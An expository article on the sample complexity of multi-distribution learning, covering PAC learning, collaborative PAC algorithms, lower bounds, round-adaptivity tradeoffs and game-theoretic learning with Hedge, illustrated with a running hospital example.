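# Sample complexity of learning guarantees that hold across many deployment distributions

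## Learning from one distribution and from several

Multi-distribution learning is a problem in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data a learning algorithm needs. The algorithm can draw examples from several sources, such as a hundred hospitals, and must produce a predictor with low error at every one. The problem is to determine how many examples it needs in total. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, trace the present formulation to a 2022 paper by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, which brought several older problems under one name. These problems all build on a theory of learning from a single source that is about fifty years old.

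### One source of examples

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1974) and Valiant (1984) laid the foundations of that theory, known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with medical images. Each image x has a label y, which is 1 if the image shows a certain abnormality and 0 if it does not. An unknown distribution D, for example the stream of patients at one hospital, produces the pairs (x, y). A predictor h assigns a label to every image, and its error on D is the probability that it gets a fresh pair wrong, err(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y]. The learner sees n independent pairs from D and then outputs a predictor.

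Nobody can promise that the error will be low, since the images may simply not contain enough information. PAC theory therefore fixes a hypothesis class H, a set of candidate predictors such as all neural networks of a given architecture, and compares the learner's result with the best member of the class. The learner must achieve

err(h) ≤ (smallest error of any predictor in H) + ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. The ε is the "approximately" in the name. The δ is the "probably", and it has to be there because an unlucky sample can mislead any learner. The sample complexity is the smallest n that suffices whatever D happens to be. So the guarantee assumes nothing about the patients, except that future patients come from the same distribution as the ones in the sample.

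In the realizable case, some predictor in H makes no errors. The agnostic case drops that assumption. Haussler introduced the agnostic case in 1992 and Kearns and colleagues in 1994, according to *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016). The natural method in both cases is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the predictor in H with the fewest errors on the sample.

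When H is finite and the problem is realizable, we can bound the probability that ERM fails. A predictor is bad if its true error exceeds ε. A bad predictor gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn). ERM can fail only if some bad predictor in H gets the whole sample right. The probability of that is at most |H|·e^(−εn), which is at most δ once n reaches ln(|H|/δ)/ε.

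Most interesting classes are infinite, which makes this count useless. Suppose each predictor classifies a patient as ill when a single blood value lies inside some interval. There are infinitely many intervals, yet the class is simple. For two patients with values 1 and 2, an interval can contain neither value, only the first, only the second, or both, so the class can produce all four labellings of the pair. If a third patient has value 3, any interval that contains 1 and 3 also contains 2, so no predictor in the class can label the outer two ill and the middle one healthy. The same is true of any three values.

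The VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way. It is 2 for intervals and 3 for half-planes, which label the points on one side of a straight line. *Noise in Classification* (Balcan and Haghtalab, 2020) gives the VC dimension of linear rules, the case that matters most in practice. Rules that compare a weighted sum of d measurements with zero have VC dimension d. The number of adjustable parameters is often a fair guide to the VC dimension, but predictors that label x by the sign of sin(θx) have a single parameter θ and an infinite VC dimension.

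A learner needs a sample that grows with the VC dimension d. Suppose a class can label 2,000 equally likely points in every possible way, and the learner has seen 1,000 examples. At least 1,000 points remain unseen, and the labels so far carry no information about them, because for every way of labeling the unseen points, some member of the class produces that labeling and fits the examples already seen. Balcan and Haghtalab call it surprising that the VC dimension also determines how many samples are enough.

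### Why measuring an error is expensive

*The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) sets the two classical rates side by side. Up to constant factors, the sample complexity is

(d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case, and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case,

with lower bounds that match. ERM attains the agnostic rate. In the realizable case the standard bound for ERM has an extra factor of log(1/ε) on the d term, which a more elaborate learner due to Hanneke removes. The failure probability hardly matters in either formula. With d = 1,000, asking for a failure chance of one in a million adds about 14 to the 1,000.

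The sample size grows as 1/ε² in the agnostic case because measuring how often a predictor makes mistakes takes far more examples than detecting that it makes any. With ε = 0.05, consider first the realizable case, where a perfect predictor exists and the learner can discard a candidate after a single mistake. A candidate that errs 5% of the time has less than a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 60 examples. In the agnostic case every candidate may make mistakes, and the learner has to distinguish an error rate of 30% from one of 35%. On 20 examples, these predictors make about 6 and 7 mistakes, but chance typically shifts each count by 2. On 400 examples, which is 1/ε², they make about 120 and 140 mistakes and chance shifts each count by about 9, so the difference starts to become detectable. Sampling noise in a frequency shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving ε quadruples the number of examples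 needed.

ERM has to get such comparisons right for the whole class at once. Balcan and Haghtalab explain that one way to ensure this is to take a sample large enough that the observed error of every predictor in H is within ε of its true error. They say this "uniform convergence" requires about d/ε² examples, and note that fields such as medical imaging may not have that much data.

The square is the worst case, and a result from August 2026 shows exactly when a learner has to pay it. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, write L* for the smallest error in the class and construct a learner whose excess over L* is, up to a constant and with the δ terms left out,

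√(L*·d/n) + d/n.

No learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Setting the excess to ε and solving for n gives about L*·d/ε² + d/ε. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, that comes to 140,000 samples if the best predictor errs 30% of the time, 24,000 if it errs 1% of the time and 20,000 if it never errs. The 1/ε² term comes from errors that even the best predictor in H makes. Such errors can occur even when a scan fully determines the diagnosis, because the rule may be too complicated for any predictor in H. Ben-David and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the 1/ε² term remains in this case for every class whose members can disagree on unboundedly many inputs.

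### One predictor for many sources

Now let there be k distributions D₁, …, D_k, and write errᵢ(h) for the error of h on Dᵢ. The benchmark is the best worst-case error that any single predictor in the class achieves:

OPT = min over h in H of the largest errᵢ(h).

The learner must output a predictor whose largest errᵢ is at most OPT + ε, again with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a min-max objective because it minimises a maximum. The guarantee is still relative to OPT, so if OPT is 0.3, a learner that meets it may output a predictor that is wrong about a third of the time at some hospital.

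With several distributions, the learner may also choose which one to sample next based on what it has already seen. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) defines sample complexity as the total number of samples drawn across all distributions and rounds.

Researchers arrived at this objective while working on different problems. In collaborative learning, which Blum, Haghtalab, Procaccia and Qiao studied in 2017, several parties train a model together, and each wants it to work on its own data. Min-max fairness requires a model to serve the worst-off group in a population as well as possible. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a model to minimise its largest loss over known groups, so that it performs well in many deployment environments.

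Pooling everyone's data and running ERM on it is simple but can go wrong, as a toy example in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) shows. Suppose the class contains only two predictors. One has an error of 0.3 at every hospital, while the other has an error of 0 at half of the hospitals and 0.5, no better than a coin toss, at the rest.

| | Error at half the hospitals | Error at the other half | Average | Worst |
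|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady predictor | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Patchy predictor | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If every hospital contributes equally, pooled ERM picks the patchy predictor, because its average error is 0.25 and the steady predictor's is 0.3. But the patchy predictor's error at the worst hospitals is 0.2 above OPT, which is 0.3. More data would only make ERM more likely to pick it, because ERM minimises average error rather than worst-case error. If more than 60% of the pool came from the hospitals where the patchy predictor fails, its average error would rise above 0.3 and ERM would pick the steady one. But the learner has no advance information about which hospitals those are.

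A predictor can have a low average error across distributions and still be wrong every time on some of them. Dwork and colleagues point out that an average error of 0.25 is compatible with perfect predictions on three quarters of the distributions and only wrong predictions on the rest. If a predictor is always wrong at one of a hundred equally weighted hospitals and always right at the others, its average error is 0.01.

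In the realizable case, a crude remedy is to train pooled ERM until its average error over the k distributions is at most ε/k. Errors cannot be negative, so no single error can then exceed ε. Pooled ERM can reach this average because a perfect predictor exists, but the stricter target raises the required sample size from d/ε to dk/ε. This remedy does not work in the agnostic case because, as the toy example shows, the predictor with the lowest average error may be the wrong one to learn.

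Changing the objective does work there. Dwork and colleagues use a min-max version of ERM, which estimates every predictor's error on each distribution separately, then chooses the predictor whose largest estimate is smallest. In the toy example, it chooses the steady predictor once the estimates are accurate enough. If all the estimates are correct to within ε, the chosen predictor's largest error is within 2ε of OPT, because its largest estimate is no higher than the best predictor's and each of the two can be off by ε. But the method needs uniform convergence on each of the k distributions, which takes about d/ε² samples from each.

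### Multiply or add

As a running example, suppose the class has VC dimension d = 1,000, there are k = 100 hospitals, and ε = 0.05. The sample sizes given for this example ignore constants and logarithms. This is a large omission, since the constant that Mathiasen and colleagues prove for their optimal learner is in the hundreds of millions. The figures therefore show how sample sizes grow and compare, but they are not estimates of how much data a hospital needs.

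| | One hospital | 100 hospitals, if costs multiply | 100 hospitals, if costs add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable | d/ε = 20,000 | dk/ε = 2 million | (d + k)/ε = 22,000 |
| Agnostic | d/ε² = 400,000 | dk/ε² = 40 million | (d + k)/ε² = 440,000 |

In the agnostic case, learning each hospital separately requires 40 million samples, and so does min-max ERM. The right-hand column shows the sample sizes one might hope for, where a guarantee for a hundred hospitals requires a tenth more samples than a guarantee for one.

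Two extreme cases give some support to this hope. If all hundred hospitals had identical patients, 400,000 samples from anywhere would be enough for all of them. Suppose instead that the class can assign any labels to 1,000 kinds of case, and that each hospital sees only ten kinds, which occur nowhere else. Each hospital's problem then has dimension 10 and needs 4,000 samples, so the total is again 400,000. The k in d + k naturally corresponds to testing a predictor at every hospital. Once the predictor is fixed, measuring its error at one hospital takes about 1/ε² = 400 cases regardless of d, or 40,000 for all hundred.

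Between those extremes, the hospitals partly overlap but favour different predictors, and it is much less clear whether a learner can avoid drawing a full-sized sample from each. Awasthi and colleagues note that if the data sets have fixed sizes, the total number of samples must be at least of order dk/ε². Any one of the hospitals might be the difficult one, so every data set has to be large enough for that possibility, and most of the data are superfluous. A learner that chooses where to sample next might find the difficult hospitals first and concentrate its sampling there. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* that, with this approach, the number of samples needed in the agnostic case can grow with d + k rather than dk, up to logarithmic factors, provided that the predictor may be randomised. The first additive results, however, came from the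 realizable case, where a single mistake is enough to show that a predictor has failed.

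## Collaborative PAC learning when one predictor is right everywhere

In *Collaborative PAC Learning*, Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017) considered k players who each have their own distribution and want to learn the same unknown target function. The target belongs to the hypothesis class H, so this is the realizable case, and the learner must have error at most ε on every distribution.

The problem has a centralised and a personalised version. In the centralised version, the learner outputs a single predictor, as when several hospitals with different patients all deploy the same disease classifier. In the personalised version, each player may receive a different predictor, as when the branches of a department store pool their sales data but choose their own stock. The personalised version is no harder, since the learner can give everyone the same predictor. Neither version requires the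 output to belong to H. Blum and colleagues measure success by the overhead, the number of samples needed for k distributions divided by the number needed for one. Learning each distribution separately has an overhead of k.

### Halving the number of unfinished hospitals

A low average error guarantees a fairly low error for most hospitals. The personalised algorithm applies this fact repeatedly until no hospital is left.

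If the learner draws equally from all hundred hospitals and picks a predictor in H that fits every example, a sample of order d/ε is enough to bring the predictor's average error over the hospitals down to ε/4, which is 0.0125 in the running example. At most 50 hospitals can then have an error above 0.025, because 51 would push the average above 0.0125. This is an instance of Markov's inequality, which implies that at most half of a set of nonnegative values can exceed twice their average.

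The learner does not yet know which hospitals are the good ones, so it draws a fresh batch from each and accepts the predictor there if the observed error is at most 3ε/4, or 0.0375. The test must accept hospitals with a true error below 0.025 and reject those above 0.05, and it may do either in between. On 400 images, these two error rates produce about 10 and 20 mistakes, and chance shifts each count by only three or four. Because the error rates are close to zero and differ by a factor of two, a batch of order 1/ε per hospital (times a logarithmic factor, so that all the tests are correct at once) is enough, instead of 1/ε².

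Hospitals that pass keep the predictor and drop out. The learner then starts again with an equal mixture of the remaining hospitals. At least half drop out each round, so 100 hospitals shrink to at most 50, then 25, 12, 6, 3, 1 and none. Seven rounds are therefore enough for 100 hospitals, and about log k rounds are enough for k hospitals.

Each round costs d/ε for learning, whatever the number of hospitals in the mixture. The tests shrink along with the number of unfinished hospitals: 100, then at most 50, then 25 and so on, or at most 197 tests altogether. So the learning costs about d·log k/ε and the testing about k/ε, with further logarithms of k, 1/ε and 1/δ. Without the logarithms the total is

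Õ((d + k)/ε),

or 22,000 in the running example. The crude remedy of driving the average error down to ε/k needed dk/ε, which is 2 million. Halving is cheaper because it never asks for an average error below ε/4, however many hospitals there are.

### One predictor by majority vote

The halving algorithm produces up to seven predictors, and using them requires knowing which hospital a patient comes from. Blum and colleagues point out that letting the seven predictors vote can fail in the centralised version. A hospital that drops out after the first round contributes nothing to the later samples, so the six later predictors may all perform badly at that hospital and outvote the one that works.

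The algorithm keeps sampling from all the hospitals. In each round, it groups them by how many earlier predictors failed on them, draws a full-sized sample from each group, and finds one predictor that fits all the samples. This predictor fails on at most an eighth of each group, so a hospital can accumulate failures in most rounds only if it is repeatedly in that eighth. For a hundred hospitals, the algorithm runs 87 rounds, and fewer than 40% of the resulting predictors fail on any one hospital.

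Call a predictor good for a hospital if its error there is at most ε/6, and suppose that at least 60% of the predictors are good for each hospital. When the majority vote mislabels a patient, at least half of all the predictors are wrong about that patient. At most 40% of the predictors are bad, so at least one in six of the good ones must also be wrong. If the vote were wrong on more than a fraction ε of a hospital's patients, the good predictors would have an average error above ε/6 there, which contradicts the definition of good. The vote therefore has an error of at most ε at every hospital.

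Grouping raises the overhead to order ln² k, compared with ln k for the personalised version, because there can be about log k groups in each of about log k rounds and each group needs its own sample. *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2018) and *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning* (Nguyễn and Zakynthinou, 2018) independently removed the extra factor by replacing the groups with weights. Every hospital starts with weight 1. In each round the learner draws one sample from the weighted mixture, fits a predictor, tests it at every hospital, and doubles the weight of each hospital where it failed. After the last round, the learner combines all the predictors by vote.

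The proof compares two rates of growth. In the version of Nguyễn and Zakynthinou, the hospitals where a round's predictor fails hold at most an eighth of the total weight, so the total grows by a factor of at most 9/8 per round and after t rounds is at most k·(9/8)^t. A hospital that has failed e times has weight 2^e, and its weight cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

e ≤ 0.17t + log₂ k.

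With t = 5·log₂ k, the right-hand side is 0.37t, below the 40% that the vote can tolerate. For a hundred hospitals, this means 35 rounds, each with one sample of size on the order of d/ε.

The tests still use more samples than necessary, because ensuring that every test is correct makes each batch larger by a factor of about ln(k/δ). Chen and colleagues let each test, and each attempt at learning, fail with a probability of 1%, since a vote over many rounds can still be correct when a few of them fail. The total number of samples is then of order (ln k + ln(1/δ))·(d + k)/ε. The constants in this proof are very large. For a hundred hospitals and δ = 0.01, it requires about 18,000 rounds, although Chen and colleagues used about 10·log k in their experiments.

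Those experiments, which used decision trees as the predictors, show when the weighting is worthwhile. When Chen and colleagues split a telescope data set at random into ten parts, the ten distributions were alike and plain pooling needed the fewest samples. In another version, one distribution held all the examples of one class and the other nine were identical copies of the other class. Pooling did badly on that version, while the weighted algorithm worked well. Across the five data sets with unlike distributions, the weighted algorithm nearly always needed fewer samples than both pooling and the 2017 algorithm.

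Chen and colleagues note that in the worst case their algorithms may need about k times as many samples from one player as from the average player. In the running example, the average is 220 samples per hospital, but a single hospital might have to supply a large part of the 22,000 total. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the samples can be spread more evenly without increasing the total.

The vote also needs fewer samples than a simpler learner that draws a well-chosen sample and outputs any member of H that fits it. Blum and colleagues show that the simpler learner can need about dk/ε samples, even if it knows in advance how many to draw from each hospital. In their example, each hospital has its own d rare kinds of case, all healthy, and a predictor in H may call up to d kinds ill. If the learner has seen fewer than half of the rare kinds at some hospital, then some predictor in H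 fits all the data but calls the unseen kinds ill, and its error at that hospital exceeds ε. To rule this out, the learner must see about half of the rare kinds at all k hospitals.

Each predictor in this class can fail at no more than one hospital, because a failure requires more than half of its d wrong labels. The weights keep the failures from repeatedly falling on the same hospital, so a vote among several predictors can succeed at every hospital even if each predictor fails at one.

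### Where the logarithm comes from

A hundred hospitals need somewhat more than d + k because all hundred guarantees have to hold at once. The lower bound of Blum and colleagues isolates this effect. Each hospital either sees only one common, trivial kind of case, or also sees a rare kind of its own, which appears with probability 2ε. One coin toss decides whether the hospital has a rare kind, and another decides that kind's correct label. A learner that has not seen the rare kind can only guess its label, and a wrong guess gives an error of 2ε.

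After n samples from a hospital, the chance of having missed a rare kind that exists there is about e^(−2εn). With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a single hospital needs about 46 samples to reduce this chance to δ. With k = 100 hospitals, the chance at each must be near δ/k to keep the combined chance near δ, which takes about 92 samples per hospital. Adaptively choosing which hospital to sample does not help, because data from one hospital carry no information about another. The total number of samples is of order k·ln(k/δ)/ε.

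The class in this construction has VC dimension d = k, so the result cannot show whether the logarithm belongs to the d term or the k term. Chen and colleagues set out to treat all values of d and k, and state a lower bound of order

max(d·ln k, k·ln d)/ε.

This would make their algorithm optimal as long as k is at most polynomial in d. The condition is needed because the algorithm uses k·ln k samples where the bound has k·ln d. If k = d³, these differ only by a factor of three, but if k is exponential in d, k·ln k is much larger.

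The d·ln k term is doubtful, however. In 2023 Awasthi and colleagues posed as an open problem whether multi-distribution learning really needs d·log k samples, and Deng and Qiao (2024), in *Collaborative Learning with Different Labeling Functions*, still call it open, including in the realizable case. The proof by Chen and colleagues suggests why. When d is larger than k, the proof gives each hospital a separate part of the problem with dimension d/k and requires the learner to solve each part with a failure probability near δ/k. On a single distribution, a smaller failure probability adds a logarithm to the dimension rather than multiplying it. Each part therefore needs about (d/k + ln k)/ε samples, and the k parts together need about (d + k·ln k)/ε, so the proof establishes the logarithmic factor only for the k term.

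If we keep only the ln k factors and still ignore constants, (d + k·ln k)/ε is about 29,000 in the running example, while (d·ln k + k·ln k)/ε is about 101,000. Awasthi and colleagues believe the d·ln k term is necessary. They observe that without it, adding distributions would require almost no extra samples whenever the VC dimension accounts for most of the sample size.

### How often the learner must go back for more data

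These algorithms all use the results of one round to decide where to sample next, which is inconvenient because each round has to wait for the previous one. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao examine how much of this adaptivity is necessary in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*. A single round requires on the order of dk/ε samples, a result they describe as folklore. They show that with r rounds the number falls to about d·k^(Θ(1/r))/ε, where the exponent Θ(1/r) is between 1/r and 2/r.

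Their algorithm is a form of boosting, which combines several mediocre predictors into a good one by training each on the errors of earlier ones. Boosting usually weights training examples, but this algorithm weights hospitals. In each round, the learner fits a predictor to the weighted mixture, tests it at every hospital, then raises the weights of hospitals where it failed and lowers the weights of those where it succeeded. The final predictor is again a majority vote.

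With only a few rounds, each predictor must work on more of the hospitals. Let p be the largest share of the hospitals, by weight, on which a round's predictor may fail. By Markov's inequality, the learner can ensure this by training to an average error of order pε, which takes about d/(pε) samples. After r rounds, the share of hospitals without a clear majority of good predictors is at most about (4p)^(r/2). Each hospital is a share of 1/k, so no such hospital remains once this bound drops below 1/k. That happens when p is of order k^(−2/r), and the learner then needs about k^(2/r)·d/ε samples for training, plus about k/ε for the tests. With log₂ k rounds, the factor k^(2/r) is 4, so the rate is additive again.

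An older boosting scheme by Schapire does better than this formula for three rounds. With a hundred hospitals, the learner chooses p = 1/20.

1. It trains the first predictor on all hospitals equally, so that it fails on at most five.
2. It trains the second on a mixture that gives half the weight to the hospitals where the first failed and half to those where it succeeded.
3. It trains the third on the hospitals where exactly one of the first two failed.

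The majority vote of the three predictors fails on at most a fraction 3p² − 2p³ = 0.00725 of the hospitals. That is less than one of the hundred hospitals, so the vote fails on none. In general, for k hospitals, p is 1/√(4k) and the number of samples needed is of order d√k/ε.

| Rounds | Samples that may be necessary | Samples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 2 million |
| 2 | 200,000 | 2 million |
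| 3 | 93,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 63,000 | 200,000 |
| About log k | 22,000 | 22,000 |

The table applies these bounds to the running example, without constants and logarithms. With only 100 distributions, leaving out the logarithm makes the last row look better than it should. The square root of 100 is 10 and the base-2 logarithm is about 7, so restoring the logarithm could remove most of the apparent gap between three rounds and seven. The advantage of more rounds becomes clear only with many more distributions, such as a million, where the square root is 1,000 and the logarithm is about 20.

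The middle column is based on an instance in which the hospitals differ in difficulty and the learner does not know by how much. The predictors are parity functions, each of which computes whether an odd number of bits are 1 in a fixed subset of the d bits that describe a patient. The learner can infer nothing about a patient's label until it has seen enough related patients. A hospital of difficulty s has patients from an s-dimensional space, and the learner needs about s independent examples from it. Samples from one hospital do not help with the others.

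Suppose that among a hundred hospitals, one has difficulty 300, ten have difficulty 30 and the other 89 have difficulty 3. These difficulties add up to 867, so they fit into a class with d = 1,000. A learner with three rounds first draws about 3 examples from every hospital, which is enough for the 89 easy ones. It then draws 30 from each of the remaining eleven and finally 300 from the last one, for a total of 930 examples. A learner with two rounds can draw 30 from every hospital and then 300 from the hardest one, for a total of 3,300, or it can draw 3 from every hospital and then 300 from each of the remaining eleven, for a total of 3,600. No plan can separate the hospitals of difficulty 30 from the one of difficulty 300 early, because they look exactly alike after a handful of samples. A learner with one round needs 300 from every hospital, or 30,000 in total.

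Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao extend this to r + 1 levels of difficulty, each k^(1/r) times harder than the one before, so that a learner with r rounds always has one level too many. To bring in the factor 1/ε they dilute every hospital with a trivial case that all predictors label correctly, so that only about one sample in 1/ε is informative. Their proof requires d to be at least of order k·log k, which the running example satisfies if constants are ignored. It follows that a near-optimal total requires almost log k rounds, so the 2017 and 2018 algorithms could not save much on this count. (In the agnostic case the corresponding algorithm takes about √k rounds.)

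### When no predictor is right everywhere

The additive rate relies on a predictor in H that never errs, but a small violation of this assumption does little harm. Nguyễn and Zakynthinou show that, with roughly as many samples as in the realizable case, a voting algorithm reaches an error of at most (2 + α)·OPT + ε on every distribution, where α is a constant that the user picks. The factor of 2 comes from the vote. If every predictor errs on 1% of patients, the errors may overlap so that, for 2% of patients, half of the predictors are wrong. The guarantee is useful when OPT is 0.01, but when OPT is 0.3 it allows an error above 0.6, which is worse than tossing a coin. Random label errors can do more harm. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) prove in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* that even a constant rate of label noise can destroy the additive 1/ε rate.

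Hospitals may also disagree about the labels themselves. Two of them might apply different diagnostic criteria to the same scan, and then no single predictor can satisfy both. Deng and Qiao study the personalised problem under a weaker assumption: there are m predictors in H such that every distribution has at least one among them with an error of at most ε. The learner does not know which distributions go together. They show that

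Õ((m·d + k)/ε)

samples suffice for an error of at most 8ε everywhere, and the 8 can be any constant above 1. If the hundred hospitals in the running example followed five different criteria, this would come to about 102,000 samples. With m = 1 the formula gives the earlier rate, and with m = k the hospitals have nothing in common and the cost is that of learning each separately.

The proof reduces the new problem to the old one. Deng and Qiao add the hospital's name to each patient's data and define a larger class, in which each member consists of m predictors from H and a list assigning one of them to each hospital. Some member of this class is nearly right everywhere, so a version of the halving algorithm applies. The larger class also has a larger VC dimension. The m predictors contribute about m·d, and the list adds only about k·log m, because there are m^k possible lists and the sample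 size depends on the logarithm of their number. With logarithmic factors included, the leading term is m·d·log(k/m)/ε. Deng and Qiao's proof that this term is necessary assumes that d·log k is necessary for a single shared predictor. Whether that assumption holds is the open problem of Awasthi and colleagues.

The algorithm also has to find a grouping of the hospitals in which one predictor fits all the data in each group, and this is computationally hard. Deng and Qiao prove that for m ≥ 3 it is NP-hard for essentially every family of classes with growing VC dimension, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. For some classes, the task amounts to colouring a graph. In these classes, any data set that no predictor fits contains two examples that no predictor fits together. Two hospitals are linked in the graph if no predictor fits the data of both, and a colouring that gives linked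 hospitals different colours is a valid grouping. Finding a colouring with three colours is a classic hard problem, but efficient algorithms can find one with somewhat more. For m = 3, the best of these algorithms leads to a sample size about k^0.2 times the additive rate, or about 2.5 times for a hundred hospitals.

The computation becomes easy if all the hospitals see the same mix of patients and differ only in how they label those patients. Then an efficient learner needs to run ERM on the original class at most m times, and the sample size remains of order (m·d + k)/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

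## Learning as a game against the worst distribution

The halving algorithm works because a predictor whose average error is close to zero can have a high error at only a few hospitals. When the best predictor in the class errs on 30% of patients, a learner can at best bring the average down to about 0.3, and Markov's inequality then guarantees only that at most half of the hospitals have an error above 0.6. The relevant quantity is now the excess over OPT, which can be negative, so some hospitals can have a large excess even when the average is low, as happened with the patchy predictor.

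Voting can also fail. Nguyễn and Zakynthinou report that the 2017 voting algorithm still works if some predictor has an error of at most ε/100 on every distribution, which is one patient in 2,000 in the running example. With larger errors, predictors that are accurate at different hospitals can conflict. For example, two hospitals might see the same scans but apply diagnostic criteria that disagree on 60% of them, and the class might contain one predictor for each set of criteria.

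| | Error at hospital A | Error at hospital B | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Predictor 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Even mixture | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The voting proof requires that, at each hospital, most of the voters are good. Here each predictor is good at only one hospital, so however many copies of each vote, at least half of the voters fail at A or at least half fail at B. If predictor 1 has more votes, the majority vote always agrees with it and errs on 60% of patients at hospital B.

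The last row of the table shows a randomised predictor, which tosses a coin for each patient to choose between the two predictors. Its expected error is 0.3 at both hospitals, half of OPT. It can be lower than OPT because OPT is the best that a single member of the class can do.

Nguyễn and Zakynthinou had already used randomised predictors in 2018 to reach an error of (1 + α)·OPT + ε, with a number of samples that grows as 1/(α³ε²). Unless OPT is small, an error of OPT + ε requires α to be about as small as ε, so the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁵. At ε = 0.05, this is 8,000 times as large as 1/ε². Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, removed this extra factor for finite classes by treating the choice of predictor and the choice of hospital as moves in a game.

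### Why an equilibrium is enough

The game has two players, both parts of the learning algorithm. The learner chooses a predictor h and the adversary chooses a hospital i. The learner's loss is errᵢ(h), which the learner tries to minimize and the adversary tries to maximize. The game is zero-sum because the adversary gains exactly what the learner loses.

Both players may randomise. If the learner draws h from a probability distribution p over the class and the adversary draws i from weights q over the hospitals, the expected payment is

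err_q(p) = Σᵢ Σₕ q(i)·p(h)·errᵢ(h).

A pair (p, q) is an ε-equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy while the other stays put. In any such pair, p is a randomised predictor whose worst error is at most OPT + 2ε. The proof is a chain of three inequalities:

maxᵢ errᵢ(p) ≤ err_q(p) + ε ≤ minₕ err_q(h) + 2ε ≤ OPT + 2ε.

The first holds because the adversary would gain at most ε by switching to the hospital where p is worst. The second holds because the learner could switch to the best single predictor against q. The third holds because the predictor in the class whose worst error is OPT has error at most OPT at every hospital, and therefore on any weighted average of them.

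In the game above, the even mixture of predictors and the even mixture of hospitals form an exact equilibrium. If the learner is equally likely to use either predictor, the expected payoff is 0.3 whatever the adversary does, and it is also 0.3 whatever the learner does if the adversary mixes the hospitals evenly.

### Regret and Hedge

A learner with data from unknown distributions cannot write down the table of losses and solve the game directly, but it can play repeatedly and adjust. Switching at each step to the predictor that would have been best in the previous step does badly. If the learner uses predictor 1, the adversary picks hospital B. The learner then switches to predictor 2, the adversary moves to hospital A, and the cycle repeats, with a loss of 0.6 at every step. Keeping either predictor throughout would have given an average loss of only 0.3 per step on the same sequence of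 hospitals.

That difference is called regret. For T steps in which a player chooses actions a₁, …, a_T and faces cost functions c₁, …, c_T, it is

Reg = Σₜ cₜ(aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ cₜ(a),

the total cost minus the cost of the best single action in hindsight. The switching learner has a regret of 0.3·T, which never becomes small relative to T.

Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights, avoids this by changing its action probabilities gradually. It keeps a weight for every action and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each step, it multiplies each action's weight by e^(−η·cost), where η is a step size.

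Suppose the learner in the small game starts with four times as much weight on predictor 1 as on predictor 2, and η is about 1.16, so an error of 0.6 halves a weight. The adversary always picks the hospital where the current mixture does worst.

| Step | Weights of predictors 1 and 2 | Error at A | Error at B | Hospital picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 : 1 | 0.12 | 0.48 | B |
| 2 | 2 : 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | B |
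| 3 | 1 : 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | A (tie) |
| 4 | 2 : 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | B |

The first two updates each halve the weight of predictor 1, because it errs at hospital B. The third halves the weight of predictor 2. If ties always go to A, the weights then alternate between 1 : 1 and 2 : 1 forever. The average of these two mixtures uses predictor 1 seven times in twelve and has a worst error of 0.35. With η = 0.1, the swings are much smaller and the average has a worst error of about 0.304. But Hedge then takes about 23 steps, instead of two, to correct the lopsided start.

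The general bound on Hedge's regret contains the same tradeoff, and its proof compares one weight with the total, as the proof for the voting algorithm did. Let N actions start with weight 1 and let all costs lie between 0 and 1. Because e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, a step in which Hedge has expected cost c multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηc + η²/2). If Hedge's expected costs add up to C, the total weight after T steps is at most N·e^(−ηC + η²T/2). The best action, with total cost L, still has weight e^(−ηL), and this cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms gives

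C − L ≤ ln N/η + ηT/2.

The first term is the regret from a slow start, and the second is the regret from the swings. The two are equal when η = √(2·ln N/T), which makes the regret at most √(2T·ln N). The regret per step is then at most √(2·ln N/T), which shrinks to zero as T grows and depends on the number of actions only through its logarithm.

Low regret on both sides is all that the equilibrium argument needs. Let p̄ and q̄ be the averages of the strategies that the two players used over the T steps, and let R_L and R_A be their regrets per step. The adversary's regret is what it could have gained by staying at the single worst hospital throughout. Then

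maxᵢ errᵢ(p̄) ≤ average payment + R_A ≤ minₕ err_q̄(h) + R_L + R_A ≤ OPT + R_L + R_A.

This is the same chain as before, with the regrets in place of ε. The learner therefore outputs p̄, the average over all steps. The mixture from the last step alone may be poor, as the swings in the table show.

### One example for each player

So far the players have seen the true error rates. In practice they have to estimate these rates from data, and the two players need very different amounts of it.

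The learner needs only one patient per step. It draws a hospital according to the adversary's current weights, then a patient from that hospital. Every predictor in the class classifies this patient and receives a loss of 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Each predictor's expected loss equals its error on the adversary's mixture, so one patient gives an unbiased estimate of that error for every predictor.

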